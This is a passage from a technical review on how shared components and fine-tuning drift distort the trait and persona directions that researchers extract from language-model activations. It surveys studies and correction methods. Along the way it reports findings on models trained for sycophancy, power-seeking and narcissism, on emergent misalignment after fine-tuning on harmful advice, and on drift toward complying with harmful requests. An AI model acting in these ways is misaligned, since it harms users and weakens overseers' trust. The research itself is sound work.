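Even if half of each direction's squared length is shared, the effective rank is still 92%. A value of 97% is compatible with a shared fraction of almost 0.3. Some researchers use squared singular values instead, which makes the measure more sensitive, but 97% would still be compatible with a fraction of about 0.13. A larger set gives similar results. With unsquared singular values, 50 directions with a shared fraction of 0.2 would have an effective rank of 96%.

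The comparison limits how large the shared component can be, because cosines of 0.56 to 0.96, like those between traits in the number lists, would have lowered the effective rank for the Big Five well below 97%. If the extraction was the same for all three frameworks, a template component of constant size can't explain why one set of traits overlaps more than the others. Psychologists chose the Big Five because they vary fairly independently in people, whereas an ad hoc list can easily include near-synonyms. But such a list may also include more traits that the model strongly shows or avoids by default, and the directions for these traits would contain more of the departure from the default.

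By contrast, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (*Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, 2026) found substantial overlap between the Big Five directions in a Llama and a Mistral model, both with about 8 billion parameters. They made the directions from text labelled as high or low on each trait. On a scale from 1 to 5, steering Llama toward openness instead of away from it raised openness by 3.1 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. Neuroticism still fell by 3.0 points when they made the directions perpendicular, so the link between the traits in behaviour did not depend on how much their directions overlapped. They suggest that steering moves the model along a broader social axis. A judge that rates any pleasant answer as open, agreeable and stable would produce much the same result.

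Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) reported in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* that personality traits occupy a low-rank shared subspace. This is weak evidence of overlap, because any five directions span at most five of a model's several thousand dimensions. The studies with conflicting results on the Big Five used different procedures, which suggests that the cosines between trait directions depend on the procedure as well as on the traits.

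### Opposed poles and approximate orthogonality

Feng and colleagues report that the ten pole vectors in *PERSONA* are approximately orthogonal and that opposed poles, such as outgoing and solitary, point in very different directions. Both findings would be encouraging if they came from the model's own representation of personality.

The vectors for opposite poles of a trait would have a negative cosine almost regardless of what the model represented. The positive prompt for "consistent" tells the model to use traditional methods and avoid innovative ideas, and the negative prompt tells it to do the reverse. If the prompts for the opposite pole, "inventive", make the same requests with positive and negative swapped, its vector comes from nearly the same subtraction in reverse. Every confound changes sign along with the trait, so a cosine near -1 shows that the extraction is repeatable but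 not that either vector is free of confounds.

Some of the other cosines don't fit the claim that the directions are approximately orthogonal. Calm and dependable have a cosine of 0.751, outgoing and careless 0.635, nervous and careless 0.601, and calm and careless -0.714. Under the formula, two unrelated traits would have a cosine of 0.751 if a shared component made up about three quarters of each direction's squared length.

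Feng and colleagues attribute these values to stereotypes in the training text, where calm people are also steady and reliable. The values may also reflect how far each trait departs from the model's default behavior. Without any steering, the judge scored the model at 96.1 out of 100 for calm and 93.5 for dependable, but only 13.0 for nervous and 2.8 for careless. The calm and dependable prompts therefore describe what the model already does, while the nervous and careless prompts describe a change. This would explain why Feng and colleagues found positive cosines between calm and dependable and between nervous and careless, but a negative one between calm and careless. It also fits inventive, which has an intermediate unsteered score of 63.3 and a vector that overlaps little with nervous or careless. It fits outgoing less well, because that trait's unsteered score is 45.4 but its vector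 overlaps strongly with careless. The stereotype of the impulsive extravert may explain that overlap better.

Most of what the nervous and careless vectors have in common doesn't seem to cause careless behaviour. In a steering experiment, adding the careless vector at strength 1 raised the carelessness score from 2.8 to 83.8, while adding the nervous vector at strength 2 raised it only to 18.2. The two vectors have a cosine of 0.601, so if they are about equally long, adding the nervous vector moved the activations 1.2 times as far along the careless direction as adding the careless vector did. Yet it raised the score less than a fifth as much. This isn't conclusive, because the rest of the nervous vector may make the model more careful and cancel part of the effect.

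Feng and colleagues interpret the small side effect as a sign that steering is well targeted, which is a fair conclusion about steering. To test whether two traits are independent, they also held the strength of the outgoing vector fixed and varied the strength of the compassionate vector. Agreeableness scores changed by as much as 7.4 points, and extraversion scores by at most 1.2. But they tested only this pair, which wasn't one of those with the large cosines. They also used one extraction pipeline for all ten poles, so their results can't show which overlaps would disappear with a different one.

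### Two axes that resemble human judgements

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* provides the best evidence that trait directions have real structure. It compares them with data from an online quiz in which 3.4 million people rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two traits are close in these data if characters who score high on one also score high on the other.

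They then extracted directions for 385 of the same scales from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each system prompt named a character and one pole of the scale, for example Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". The model described what it would do in ten everyday situations. Each direction was the difference between the average activations for the two poles.

Two axes explained 59% of the variation among the 385 directions. The larger (37%) separates traits such as knowledgeable, precise and diligent from ignorant, vague and lazy. The other (22%) separates warm, friendly and forgiving from cold, unfriendly and vengeful. Psychologists found similar intellectual and social axes in the 1960s by asking people which trait words belong together, and now usually call them competence and warmth.

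The agreement goes beyond the two axes. Across all 73,920 pairs of traits, the similarities in the model correlated at 0.765 with those in the human ratings. The correlation was still 0.708 without pairs that people treat as near-synonyms. It was 0.614 after the researchers removed the largest axis from every direction, so a single confound can't account for the match.

The researchers also looked for a shared component directly. The average cosine between two directions was 0.003, and they concluded that no common direction dominates. But this test only detects a component that has the same sign in every direction. The order of the poles on each scale is arbitrary. The list includes friendly–unfriendly but also cruel–kind, so a kindness component would have opposite signs in those two directions, and its effects on the average would cancel. Principal component analysis can still find a component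 with mixed signs as a main axis. Departure from the default may be such a component among the 240 traits that Lu and colleagues studied.

A measure that ignores signs gives a very different impression of the same data. The participation ratio is another way to count the dimensions that a set of vectors uses. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along axis $i$, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

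For the 385 directions it is 5.16. If the directions are about equally long and their average is close to zero, as it is here, the average squared cosine is roughly 1/5.16, or 0.19. A typical cosine is then about 0.44, positive or negative. The directions therefore overlap a great deal, even though the average cosine is only 0.003, because the positive and negative values cancel.

Both poles in this design assign the model a character, so the presence of a role and most of the departure from the default should cancel. But for each pole, the researchers used the five characters with the most extreme human ratings on that scale. If people rate the same characters as cunning and as manipulative, the prompts for both traits name some of the same characters, which makes the directions similar. The researchers therefore used the human data both to write the prompts and to judge the result. Even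 prompts that named only the characters and left out the trait gave a correlation of 0.707 with the human data on a subset of 220 traits.

Prompts that named only the trait avoid this circularity. On the same 220 traits, they gave a correlation of 0.635, compared with 0.775 for prompts that named both character and trait. The agreement with human judgement therefore mostly does not come from the character names. However, the figure comes from a selected group of traits. With trait-only prompts, the model often declined to act out harmful poles, and 18 of 54 morally loaded scales had too few usable answers for that pole. These prompts also lose the advantage of having a character in both arms, so departure from the default can again become a confound, and it may align with human approval. Assistants are trained to be knowledgeable, precise and friendly, which are the favourable ends of both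 axes.

The researchers then tested the directions on text that no extraction prompt had produced. They ran quoted lines from 256 characters whose names had not appeared in the prompts through the model, and compared the activations with all 385 directions. The resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings, and 95% of the correlations were positive. Directions made only of template effects would be unlikely to produce these correlations, so the directions must carry some information about character. The failures suggest that some of this information is tone. For example, Little John's blunt lines scored as cold and self-interested, although people rate him as a warm companion.

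## How overlap appears as traits changing together

Researchers find out which traits change together by fine-tuning many variants of a model and correlating their trait scores. A component shared by the trait directions can make the scores of unrelated traits correlate, but only when fine-tuning moves the variants along that component. Fine-tuning can also move most variants the same way whatever trait it targets, which makes scores correlate even when the directions are perpendicular.

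### From activation changes to correlations

Each variant's trait score is its change in projection relative to the original model. Researchers run every model on the same text because different words could also change the activations. They then correlate the scores for each pair of traits across the variants.

The score of variant $k$ on trait $i$ is $v_i \cdot \delta_k$, where $\delta_k$ is the change in the variant's average activation and $v_i$ is the trait direction scaled to length 1. If $\bar\delta$ is the average change, the covariance of two scores is

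$$\operatorname{Cov}(v_i \cdot \delta,\; v_j \cdot \delta) = v_i^\top \, \mathbb{E}\big[(\delta - \bar\delta)(\delta - \bar\delta)^\top\big] \, v_j = v_i^\top S \, v_j$$

The matrix $S$ is the covariance of the changes. It describes how much the variants differ from one another along each direction in activation space. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two scores gives their correlation:

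$$r_{ij} = \frac{v_i^\top S \, v_j}{\sqrt{(v_i^\top S \, v_i)(v_j^\top S \, v_j)}}$$

Without $S$, this is the formula for the cosine. If the variants vary equally in every direction, $S$ cancels and the correlation between two scores equals the cosine between their directions. The correlations then contain no information about training, because researchers could have calculated them before fine-tuning.

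Suppose that two directions have a shared component $c$ that holds 80% of their squared length, and that their specific parts are unrelated:

$$v_a = \sqrt{0.8}\,c + \sqrt{0.2}\,s_a, \qquad v_b = \sqrt{0.8}\,c + \sqrt{0.2}\,s_b$$

Here $c$, $s_a$ and $s_b$ are perpendicular and have length 1. If the variants have variance $\gamma$ along $c$ and variance $\tau$ along each specific part, and these movements are uncorrelated, then

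$$r_{ab} = \frac{0.8\,\gamma}{0.8\,\gamma + 0.2\,\tau}$$

| Variance along the shared component ($\gamma$) | Variance along each specific part ($\tau$) | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The cosine between the directions is 0.8 in every row, but the correlation ranges from 0 to 0.94. Overlap therefore distorts the result only when training moves the variants along the shared component. If the shared component has opposite signs in the two directions, the correlations become negative.

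Perpendicular directions can also give correlated scores. If datasets that make a model warmer usually make it more sycophantic too, $S$ links the two directions and their scores correlate. Researchers hope to find this relationship, so a zero cosine alone does not make the correlation an error.

### How much of a common pattern overlap can produce

Nghiem and colleagues made this measurement with seven traits and 48 training runs, and tested how much overlap alone could contribute. They replaced each run's activation change with a random vector of the same length, projected it onto the seven real trait directions, and repeated this 1,000 times. The random activation changes have no tendency to point the same way, so any common pattern in their projections comes from the overlap between trait directions and the small number of runs.

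The table gives the percentage of variation in the seven scores that the largest pattern explained. The random figures are 95th percentiles.

| Model | Real changes | Real changes, corrected for overlap | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 84.6 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral | 94.4 | 90.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen | 91.9 | 89.0 | 64.0 |
| Gemma | 99.6 | 98.3 | 78.0 |

Random changes could produce a pattern that explained about two thirds of the variation or more. This figure was highest in Gemma, whose trait directions overlap the most, and lowest in Qwen, whose directions overlap the least. A dominant pattern is therefore weak evidence by itself that traits change together. The real patterns exceeded the random ones by 17 to 28 percentage points, so the variants did have a common way of moving. (The random figures apply to the uncorrected scores, so they are not a fair comparison for the middle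 column.)

The changes also had a common direction in the full activation space, before projection onto traits. One direction explained 37% to 78% of their variation, compared with at most 13% to 24% for random changes.

The number of variants limits what such a study can show about particular pairs of traits. Nghiem and colleagues had 12 variants of each model, from four datasets with three random seeds each. With 12 independent variants, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about -0.10 to 0.83, and variants from the same dataset are not independent.

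The scores can move together without the traits changing. In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics moved the seven scores in almost the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, but not as far. Nghiem and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports, and separately on safe answers to the same questions. The safe answers moved the scores 72% as far as the dangerous ones in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. Yet models trained on safe answers gave misaligned responses at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for models trained on dangerous ones.

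The scores still contained useful information. A detector that used all seven missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints in the sports experiment and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. The two kinds of training differed partly in the relative sizes of the seven changes, which a single measure of their shared change would discard.

### Training drift

Drift is movement that fine-tuning causes regardless of the trait it targets. If $g$ is a vector of length 1 along the drift and $a_k$ is how far variant $k$ drifts, then

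$$\delta_k = a_k\, g + t_k$$

where $t_k$ is the rest of the change. If the amount of drift is unrelated to the rest, the covariance of two scores becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(a)\,(g \cdot v_i)(g \cdot v_j) + v_i^\top S_t\, v_j$$

where $S_t$ is the covariance of the remaining changes. The directions don't have to overlap for drift to link their scores. For example, let $v_i$ and $v_j$ be perpendicular, and let $g$ point exactly between them. If the drift has variance 2 and the remaining changes have variance 1 along each direction, the scores correlate at 0.5.

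Drift affects the correlations only if some variants drift further than others, because otherwise $\operatorname{Var}(a)$ is zero. Equal drift still changes every trait score relative to the original model, so a researcher who looked at one variant could mistake it for a change in several traits. In practice, variants are likely to drift by different amounts, because datasets differ in size and researchers often use different learning rates or stop training at different points.

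### Side effects of training for 24 traits

The most extensive measurements of drift in behaviour come from Hunter, Terry and colleagues in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They increased 24 traits one at a time, including sycophancy, power-seeking, cooperation and claiming to be sentient. They used four methods:

- a system prompt that asks for the trait
- eight example answers placed in the prompt
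- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning that rewards answers for showing the trait.

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though not every method suited every model. A judge scored each altered model on all 24 traits, with at least 100 test questions per trait. Hunter and colleagues call a change in an untargeted trait "spillover". They excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the targeted trait hardly changed. In the rest, spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the intended effect.

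The researchers then tested what predicts the spillover from fine-tuning on example answers. The drift prediction for a trait is its average change when they trained the same model for other traits. For example, to predict how training for cooperation changes sycophancy, they averaged the changes in sycophancy after training for every trait except those two, so the prediction uses no information about cooperation.

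| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with spillover |
|---|---|
| The same training in the other models | 0.71 |
| Drift | 0.58 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Training on "nothing in particular" | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The effect in the opposite direction, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

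Drift therefore predicted spillover as well as a system prompt for the targeted trait did, although the system-prompt result covers only two of the three models. The 0.71 may also partly reflect drift if the models drift in similar ways.

The drift prediction probably includes some real relationships between traits. The list contains several self-interested traits, such as power-seeking, narcissism and resource acquisition. If each of these raises self-preservation for reasons specific to that trait, their average will look like drift.

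The researchers avoided this problem by fine-tuning three copies of each model on datasets built like the others but not designed to elicit any trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, the resulting changes were about half the size of typical spillover. Across traits and models, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the drift estimates, so part of the drift occurs even when training targets no trait. With only three neutral runs per model, noise may have lowered both this correlation and the 0.34 in the table.

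In Qwen3.5-9B, drift mostly moved behaviour back toward the base model. Across traits, drift had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the trained assistant. The tendency of extreme scores to move toward the middle of the scale could explain some of this, but the correlation was still 0.72 after the researchers controlled for each trait's starting level. Fine-tuning may therefore undo some of the character that earlier training gave the assistant. On average, the fine-tuned model showed less care for the user, complied with more harmful requests and claimed more often to be sentient.

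This makes particular side effects hard to interpret. Averaged over the three models, training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and lowered care for the user by 0.52, in units close to standard deviations. Some of this apparent effect may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from cooperation, because the average drift in Qwen3.5-9B was 0.56 toward harmful compliance and 0.99 away from care for the user.

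The source of the training answers can also cause shared changes across variants. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers from three other models. Llama's traits moved toward those of the model that wrote the answers when that model was Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.90) or GPT-4.1-mini (0.71), but the correlation for Nemotron (0.38) was no better than chance. So if one model writes the training data for every variant, they may all move toward that model's character.

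### Three groups of traits in behaviour

Hunter and colleagues also looked for groups of traits that change together, using 19 traits that resemble concepts from human psychology. They applied factor analysis, which explains many correlations with a few underlying variables, to the judge's scores for 73 to 89 altered versions of each model. Three factors explained about half of the variance:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy
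- agreeableness and care for the user, with punitiveness and spitefulness at the opposite end
- honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

All three factors appeared in each model. The match was at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical factors, while the 95th percentile for shuffled data was 0.58. The researchers subtracted each method's average effect before the analysis, so drift of a constant size can't explain the factors. Drift of varying size still could, and spillover did tend to be larger in runs where the targeted trait changed more (a rank correlation of 0.45).

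The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three learned from the same example answers. If answers written to show narcissism also sounded reckless, narcissism and appetite for risk would rise together in every model. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the properties of the models from those of the data. The number of variants also matters, because when they used only the fine-tuning runs that increased a trait, 14 to 18 per model, the data supported only one or two factors.

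A correlation also can't show which trait affects which. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08.

### A shared axis without extraction prompts

The activation results in the same paper come from an earlier version of the data and a different model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Hunter and colleagues defined the direction for each of 24 traits as the average change in layer 31 activations from fine-tuning, measured on 50 neutral prompts.

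The cosines between all 276 pairs of these directions were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84, even for traits that were opposites in behaviour. A typical direction had 52% of its length along one shared axis. If the 24 directions had been perpendicular and equally long, each would have had about 20% of its length along their average.

These directions came from fine-tuning, not from contrasting prompts. The researchers measured the model's activations without a trait prompt, so the shared axis can't come from following one. Drift therefore causes traits to change together separately from the extraction template, and better extraction prompts would not remove it.

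This drift may reflect something all 24 datasets taught, such as answering questions in the style of the model that wrote the examples. Anisotropy may also have contributed, as it did to the overlap among Drake and Eberstadt's misalignment directions. The drift can't be the loss of an assistant's character, because training started from a base model.

After Hunter and colleagues removed the shared axis, the directions still didn't match the traits' behaviour well. Trait pairs with opposite behaviour were no more opposed in activation space than random pairs (p = 0.68). The behavioural analysis of this earlier data had found six factors, but only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. Drift alone therefore doesn't explain the mismatch. The activation changes on neutral prompts may not contain the behavioural groups, or one layer and 24 variants may be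 too little data to detect them.

### Neutral training as a comparison

Drift can differ from trait to trait even when its average is close to zero. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five small models on number lists and mathematics solutions from a teacher with no assigned preference. The average probability of naming a target animal as a favourite rose by 0.03 percentage points for number lists and fell by 0.17 for mathematics. But the probabilities for individual animals did shift, by amounts strongly related to how likely the model had been to name each animal before training.

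One solution is to compare each variant with a model given the same amount of neutral training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps the training set at 6,000 examples and changes only the share of harmful advice. It compares each variant with the model trained entirely on correct advice, which isolates the effect of the harmful content.

Subtracting one neutral model from every variant shifts all the scores for a trait by the same amount, so it leaves the correlations unchanged. Giving every variant the same amount of training should help more, because it makes their drift more equal. Another option is to use a separate neutral version of each dataset, as in the sports experiment.

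### Relationships that remain after removing common changes

Some relationships between traits survive when researchers remove the common changes. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) told a teacher model that it had a favourite colour, city or animal, then fine-tuned copies of the same model on unrelated text from the teacher, such as lists of numbers. For 30 possible preferences at a time, they measured how much each teacher's data raised the probability of every answer. Training often raised the probability of related answers. For example, numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own preference.

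The results form a table with a row for each teacher and a column for each answer. Zhao and Zhong subtracted the row and column averages from each entry and added back the overall average. Subtracting the column averages removes drift, since an answer that becomes more likely after any training has a high column average. Subtracting the row averages removes the effect of teachers whose data made every answer more likely. Related preferences still rose together in all 30 settings they tested.

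Zhao and Zhong also made a direction for each preference by subtracting the activation with no system prompt from the activation under the preference prompt. These directions should share a large component, because only one of the two activations comes from a prompt with an instruction. They added each direction to the original model's activations and recorded how the probability of every answer changed. After the same subtraction of averages, these changes correlated with the effects of training at 0.35 to 0.81 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The specific parts of prompt-based directions therefore carried information about which preferences would change together. However, a favourite colour is a much narrower trait than agreeableness, and these correlations measure the effects of steering, not the cosines between directions.

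Zhao and Zhong also found that broad shared changes came early in training and more specific ones later. Traits may therefore look more closely connected in variants with little training than in variants with more.

### Four traits that rose together in one variant

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which one kind of training moved a model along several trait directions at once. Human advisers sometimes comfort people and sometimes challenge them, but the language models in the study nearly always reassured them, which the researchers call persona collapse. To correct it, they fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in 13 ways. One variant learned to imitate human replies, most of them from Reddit and similar forums.

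They used prompt-based directions for seven traits. The original model read the replies of each variant, and the researchers compared its activations with those it had when reading its own replies. The imitation variant's replies scored higher on four directions, in standard deviations of the original model's replies:

| Direction | Change |
|---|---|
| Impolite | +2.4 |
| Apathetic | +2.1 |
| Humorous | +1.6 |
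| Evil | +1.5 |

The optimism score fell. Variants trained on model-written replies or by reinforcement learning stayed within about 0.3 of the original on all seven traits.

Kumar and colleagues caution that the names describe how they made the directions and are not psychological diagnoses. The impoliteness label has the best support. The impolite direction separated replies that a judge model marked as contemptuous from the others (AUC 0.98), although the same judge had filtered the answers used to make the direction. The sycophancy direction barely distinguished replies that challenged the user from replies that didn't (AUC 0.57). Human raters thought that imitation variants had a less fitting tone and were more likely to cause harm, but these ratings don't show that the variants were evil or apathetic.

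The four increases may come from a single change. If forum replies are blunter and less like an assistant's, they will score higher on every direction that contains bluntness or departure from the default. The imitation variants did move about half a standard deviation away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis.

One such variant can also dominate a correlation. For example, six other variants might have unrelated scores between -0.3 and 0.3 on the impolite and apathetic directions. Adding the imitation variant, at 2.4 and 2.1, would typically give a correlation of about 0.95 across all seven.

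This measurement differs from the one at the start of this section because the text changes and the model reading it does not. Kumar and colleagues split the total change into two parts. Let $a_0$ be the average activation when the original model reads a reply and $a_\theta$ the average when the variant reads it. For a request $x$, the original model's reply $y_0$ and the variant's reply $y_\theta$,

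$$a_\theta(x, y_\theta) - a_0(x, y_0) = \underbrace{a_0(x, y_\theta) - a_0(x, y_0)}_{\text{different text}} + \underbrace{a_\theta(x, y_\theta) - a_0(x, y_\theta)}_{\text{different weights}}$$

The two parts can differ greatly. One variant learned from model-written replies chosen because their approach resembled the human reply. Along the Assistant Axis, the change in its text was -0.06 standard deviations, but the change in its weights was about -0.63. A study using fixed text could therefore report that this variant had moved away from the assistant's character, although its replies had hardly changed in that respect. Kumar and colleagues point out that training can also change how a model represents things, so a direction from the original model may no longer measure the same property in the variant.

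The change in weights sometimes resembled the effect of a prompt. Giving the original model instructions about what kind of advice to write shifted its activations on the same text. The cosine between this shift and the change in weights was 0.39 for the variant just described, which was trained partly on replies from a model that had received guidance, and -0.08 for a variant trained only on replies written without guidance. Variants may therefore move along prompt-related components when a prompted model wrote their training data, which is common in studies of traits. If so, a component that the extraction template adds to every trait direction could make the variants' scores correlate. The instructions in this experiment concerned styles of advice, so confirming this would require a test with ordinary trait prompts.

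## Cancelling or removing the shared component

Researchers can design their prompts so that a shared component cancels in the subtraction, or they can remove it from the directions after computing them. Designing better prompts is usually safer, because removing the component later can also remove part of the trait.

### Matching the two arms

Opposed prompts work best when they have the same sentence structure, about the same length and equally strong wording. "You are extremely tactful" is a better match for "You are extremely blunt" than "Try to be considerate". Matching cancels the effect of having an instruction at all, but the model may still follow one prompt more fully than the other, or move further from its default under one of them.

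Lu and colleagues checked that their opposed prompts had different effects, keeping a trait only if at least ten pairs gave scores 50 or more points apart. This check can't detect whether one prompt moved the model further from its default than the other did. Politeness would pass if a model scored 95 by default, 95 when told to be polite and 20 when told to be impolite, although only one prompt changed its behaviour. A stricter method would be to compare both prompted scores with the unprompted score and choose wording that moves the model equally far in each direction. This isn't always possible, because no prompt could make a model much calmer if it is already as calm as the one Feng and colleagues studied.

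Asking the same questions in both arms cancels the questions' content, provided the filter keeps or drops both answers to a question together. Asking the same questions for every trait stops two directions from differing just because one came from medical questions and the other from business questions. But the shared component remains and may even grow, because any quirk in how these questions interact with a special instruction will affect every trait. To check for this, a researcher could extract every trait from two separate lists of questions and compare one trait's direction from the first list with another trait's direction from the second.

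Averaging over the same number of tokens in every answer prevents long answers from contributing late text that short answers lack. It doesn't remove differences in tone or elaboration, which can appear in the first sentence. The starting point matters too. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) averaged over short stories from the 50th token onward, because the emotion may not be apparent before then.

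| Design | What it cancels | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed prompts matched in wording, length and strength | presence of an instruction | unequal obedience and unequal departure from the default |
| Same questions in both arms | content of the questions | differences in how the model answers |
| Same questions for all traits | differences in topic between traits | the shared component |
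| Same number of tokens from each answer | extra late text in long answers | tone and elaboration |
| Same text read under both prompts | length, wording and refusals in the answers | effects of the prompts themselves |
| Placebo prompt as the negative arm | presence of an instruction, and obedience and departure if the placebo is equally strong | tone and length that come with the trait prompt |

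Nadaf ran the same text through the model under both prompts, which controls most tightly for differences between answers. But the text doesn't express the trait, so the direction may represent the instruction more than the behaviour.

### Placebo prompts

A placebo prompt gives the model something unrelated to the trait, such as a hobby. In the worked example with three axes, the positive arm averaged (1.0, 0.9, 0.4) on the trait, instruction-following and length. Subtracting a placebo that averaged (0, 0.9, 0.4) would leave only the trait. Subtracting a weaker placebo that averaged (0, 0.4, 0.1) would leave (1.0, 0.5, 0.3), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the trait, compared with 0.75 for a neutral prompt. To cancel the shared component, a placebo must therefore affect the model about as strongly as the trait prompt does.

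It is hard to find a prompt that is as strong as the trait prompt but irrelevant to the trait. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of models that simulate users, included a persona with an invented name and an unrelated rule to prefer options that come earlier in a list and have shorter names. On questions about the trait, this persona had an effect of 1.64 in log-odds (a scale for how strongly a model favours one answer), compared with 15.48 for a persona that described the trait. It was far too weak to match the trait prompt, but it still moved answers by 0.80 toward the default, above the 0.10 limit the researchers had set in advance for treating a shift as no effect.

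Deleting the trait text is simpler, but it changes several things. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) removed the personality descriptions from its simulated help-seekers and kept their biographies identical. This shortened the prompt from 6,243 to 1,723 characters and removed the instruction to act out the profile, which the paper notes makes no sense without one. A placebo profile of similar length, such as one about food preferences, would have kept both the instruction and the length.

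The content of a placebo also matters. Kim and Choi attribute their shared component to attending to a target, so a prompt about snails should cancel much of it from a raven direction, while a placebo about formatting might not. They also used several neutral prompts to measure how much the models' output differs between two prompts when neither assigns a trait. Without a threshold, two neutral prompts gave 8 to 40 apparent differences. With a threshold based on these differences, their main effect appeared in 102 of 192 tests with trait prompts and in none of 24 with neutral prompts. Researchers could do the same for trait directions by making a direction from each of several placebos. If two trait directions resemble each other no more than they resemble the placebo directions, their overlap is not evidence that the traits are related.

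### Regression on graded trait scores

Researchers can look for the direction that best predicts the level of a trait across many characters whose levels are known, instead of contrasting two arms. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) did this for the Big Five. Llama 3.3 70B answered a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and briefly explained each answer. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as its description. The model then answered ten general questions consistently with each description.

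For each trait, Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted

$$s_i = w^\top a_i + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $s_i$ is a trait score, $a_i$ is the average activation at that score and $w$ is the trait direction. Every prompt assigns a character, so the constant $b$ absorbs whatever all the prompts have in common. Departure from the default remains a confound if it varies with the score. If the default assistant is very agreeable, for example, disagreeable characters will tend to be further from it.

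The five regression directions had low cross-talk, meaning that directions for different traits were nearly perpendicular. Directions for the same trait agreed reasonably well whether the activations came from the prompt, its last token or the answer. The directions of greatest variation, by contrast, tended to align across traits and changed with the token position. At the last token, they were nearly perpendicular to the regression directions.

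The low cross-talk is weaker evidence of independent traits than it seems. Ten items on a five-point scale allow only 41 totals, so each regression had at most about 41 averaged activations, each with 8,192 numbers. Many directions can fit so few points perfectly, so the directions found for two traits may be nearly perpendicular whether or not the traits are related. The directions do contain trait information, because they cleanly separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait.

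Regression also answers a different question from a difference of means. With enough data, it gives

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(a, s)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The covariance term describes how activations move as the trait rises, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ then shrinks the directions in which activations vary a lot. In the earlier whitening example, two traits moved the activations along (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.9. If the activations have standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1, the regression directions have a cosine of about 0.001. They may be good predictors, but their low cosine doesn't show that the traits move the model in different ways.

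Researchers who want to know how each trait moves the activations can reverse the regression and include all the traits at once:

$$a_i = b + \sum_t s_{it}\,u_t + \ell_i\,u_{\text{length}} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation for one character and $\ell_i$ is the length of its answers. Each $u_t$ is the effect of one trait with the other traits and length held constant. These effects can be separated because the characters' graded scores cover many combinations of traits. However, controlling for length also removes part of any trait that naturally makes a character say more.

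The regression directions were better for reading traits than for controlling them. Frising and Balcells gave the model ten statements, half of them extraverted, and asked it to choose the five that fitted it. Steering with the direction from the average over the prompt moved the choices steadily from one extreme to the other, but the direction from the last token did not work reliably. Steering had no effect once the prompt included a character description, and it hardly changed answers to open questions.

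### Subtracting the mean direction

With finished directions for $k$ traits, the simplest correction is to subtract their average:

$$V_t' = V_t - \bar V, \qquad \bar V = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j$$

If each direction is a shared component plus a specific part, $V_t = c + s_t$, then subtracting the mean direction removes $c$ and leaves $V_t' = s_t - \bar s$. Sofroniew and colleagues used an equivalent step for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged the activations over stories about each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions, so they needed no separate negative arm.

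The subtraction removes $c$ completely only if every direction contains the same amount of it with the same sign. If a confound is positive in half the directions and negative in the other half, it nearly cancels in $\bar V$, so it stays in the corrected directions. Departure from the default, for example, may have opposite signs in the flippant and calm directions.

A second problem is that subtracting the mean also removes anything the traits really have in common. If empathy, patience, generosity, forgiveness and politeness all partly reflect a general warmth, subtracting their mean removes that warmth along with the template's effect, although warmth may be what the researcher hoped to find.

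The subtraction also creates negative cosines. Take $k$ unrelated traits whose specific parts are perpendicular and have length 1. After the subtraction, the dot product of two directions is

$$(s_a - \bar s)\cdot(s_b - \bar s) = 0 - \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k} = -\frac{1}{k}$$

and each direction has a squared length of $1 - 1/k$. Their cosine is therefore

$$\cos(V_a', V_b') = \frac{-1/k}{1 - 1/k} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

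| Number of traits | Cosine between unrelated traits after subtraction |
|---|---|
| 2 | -1 |
| 5 | -0.25 |
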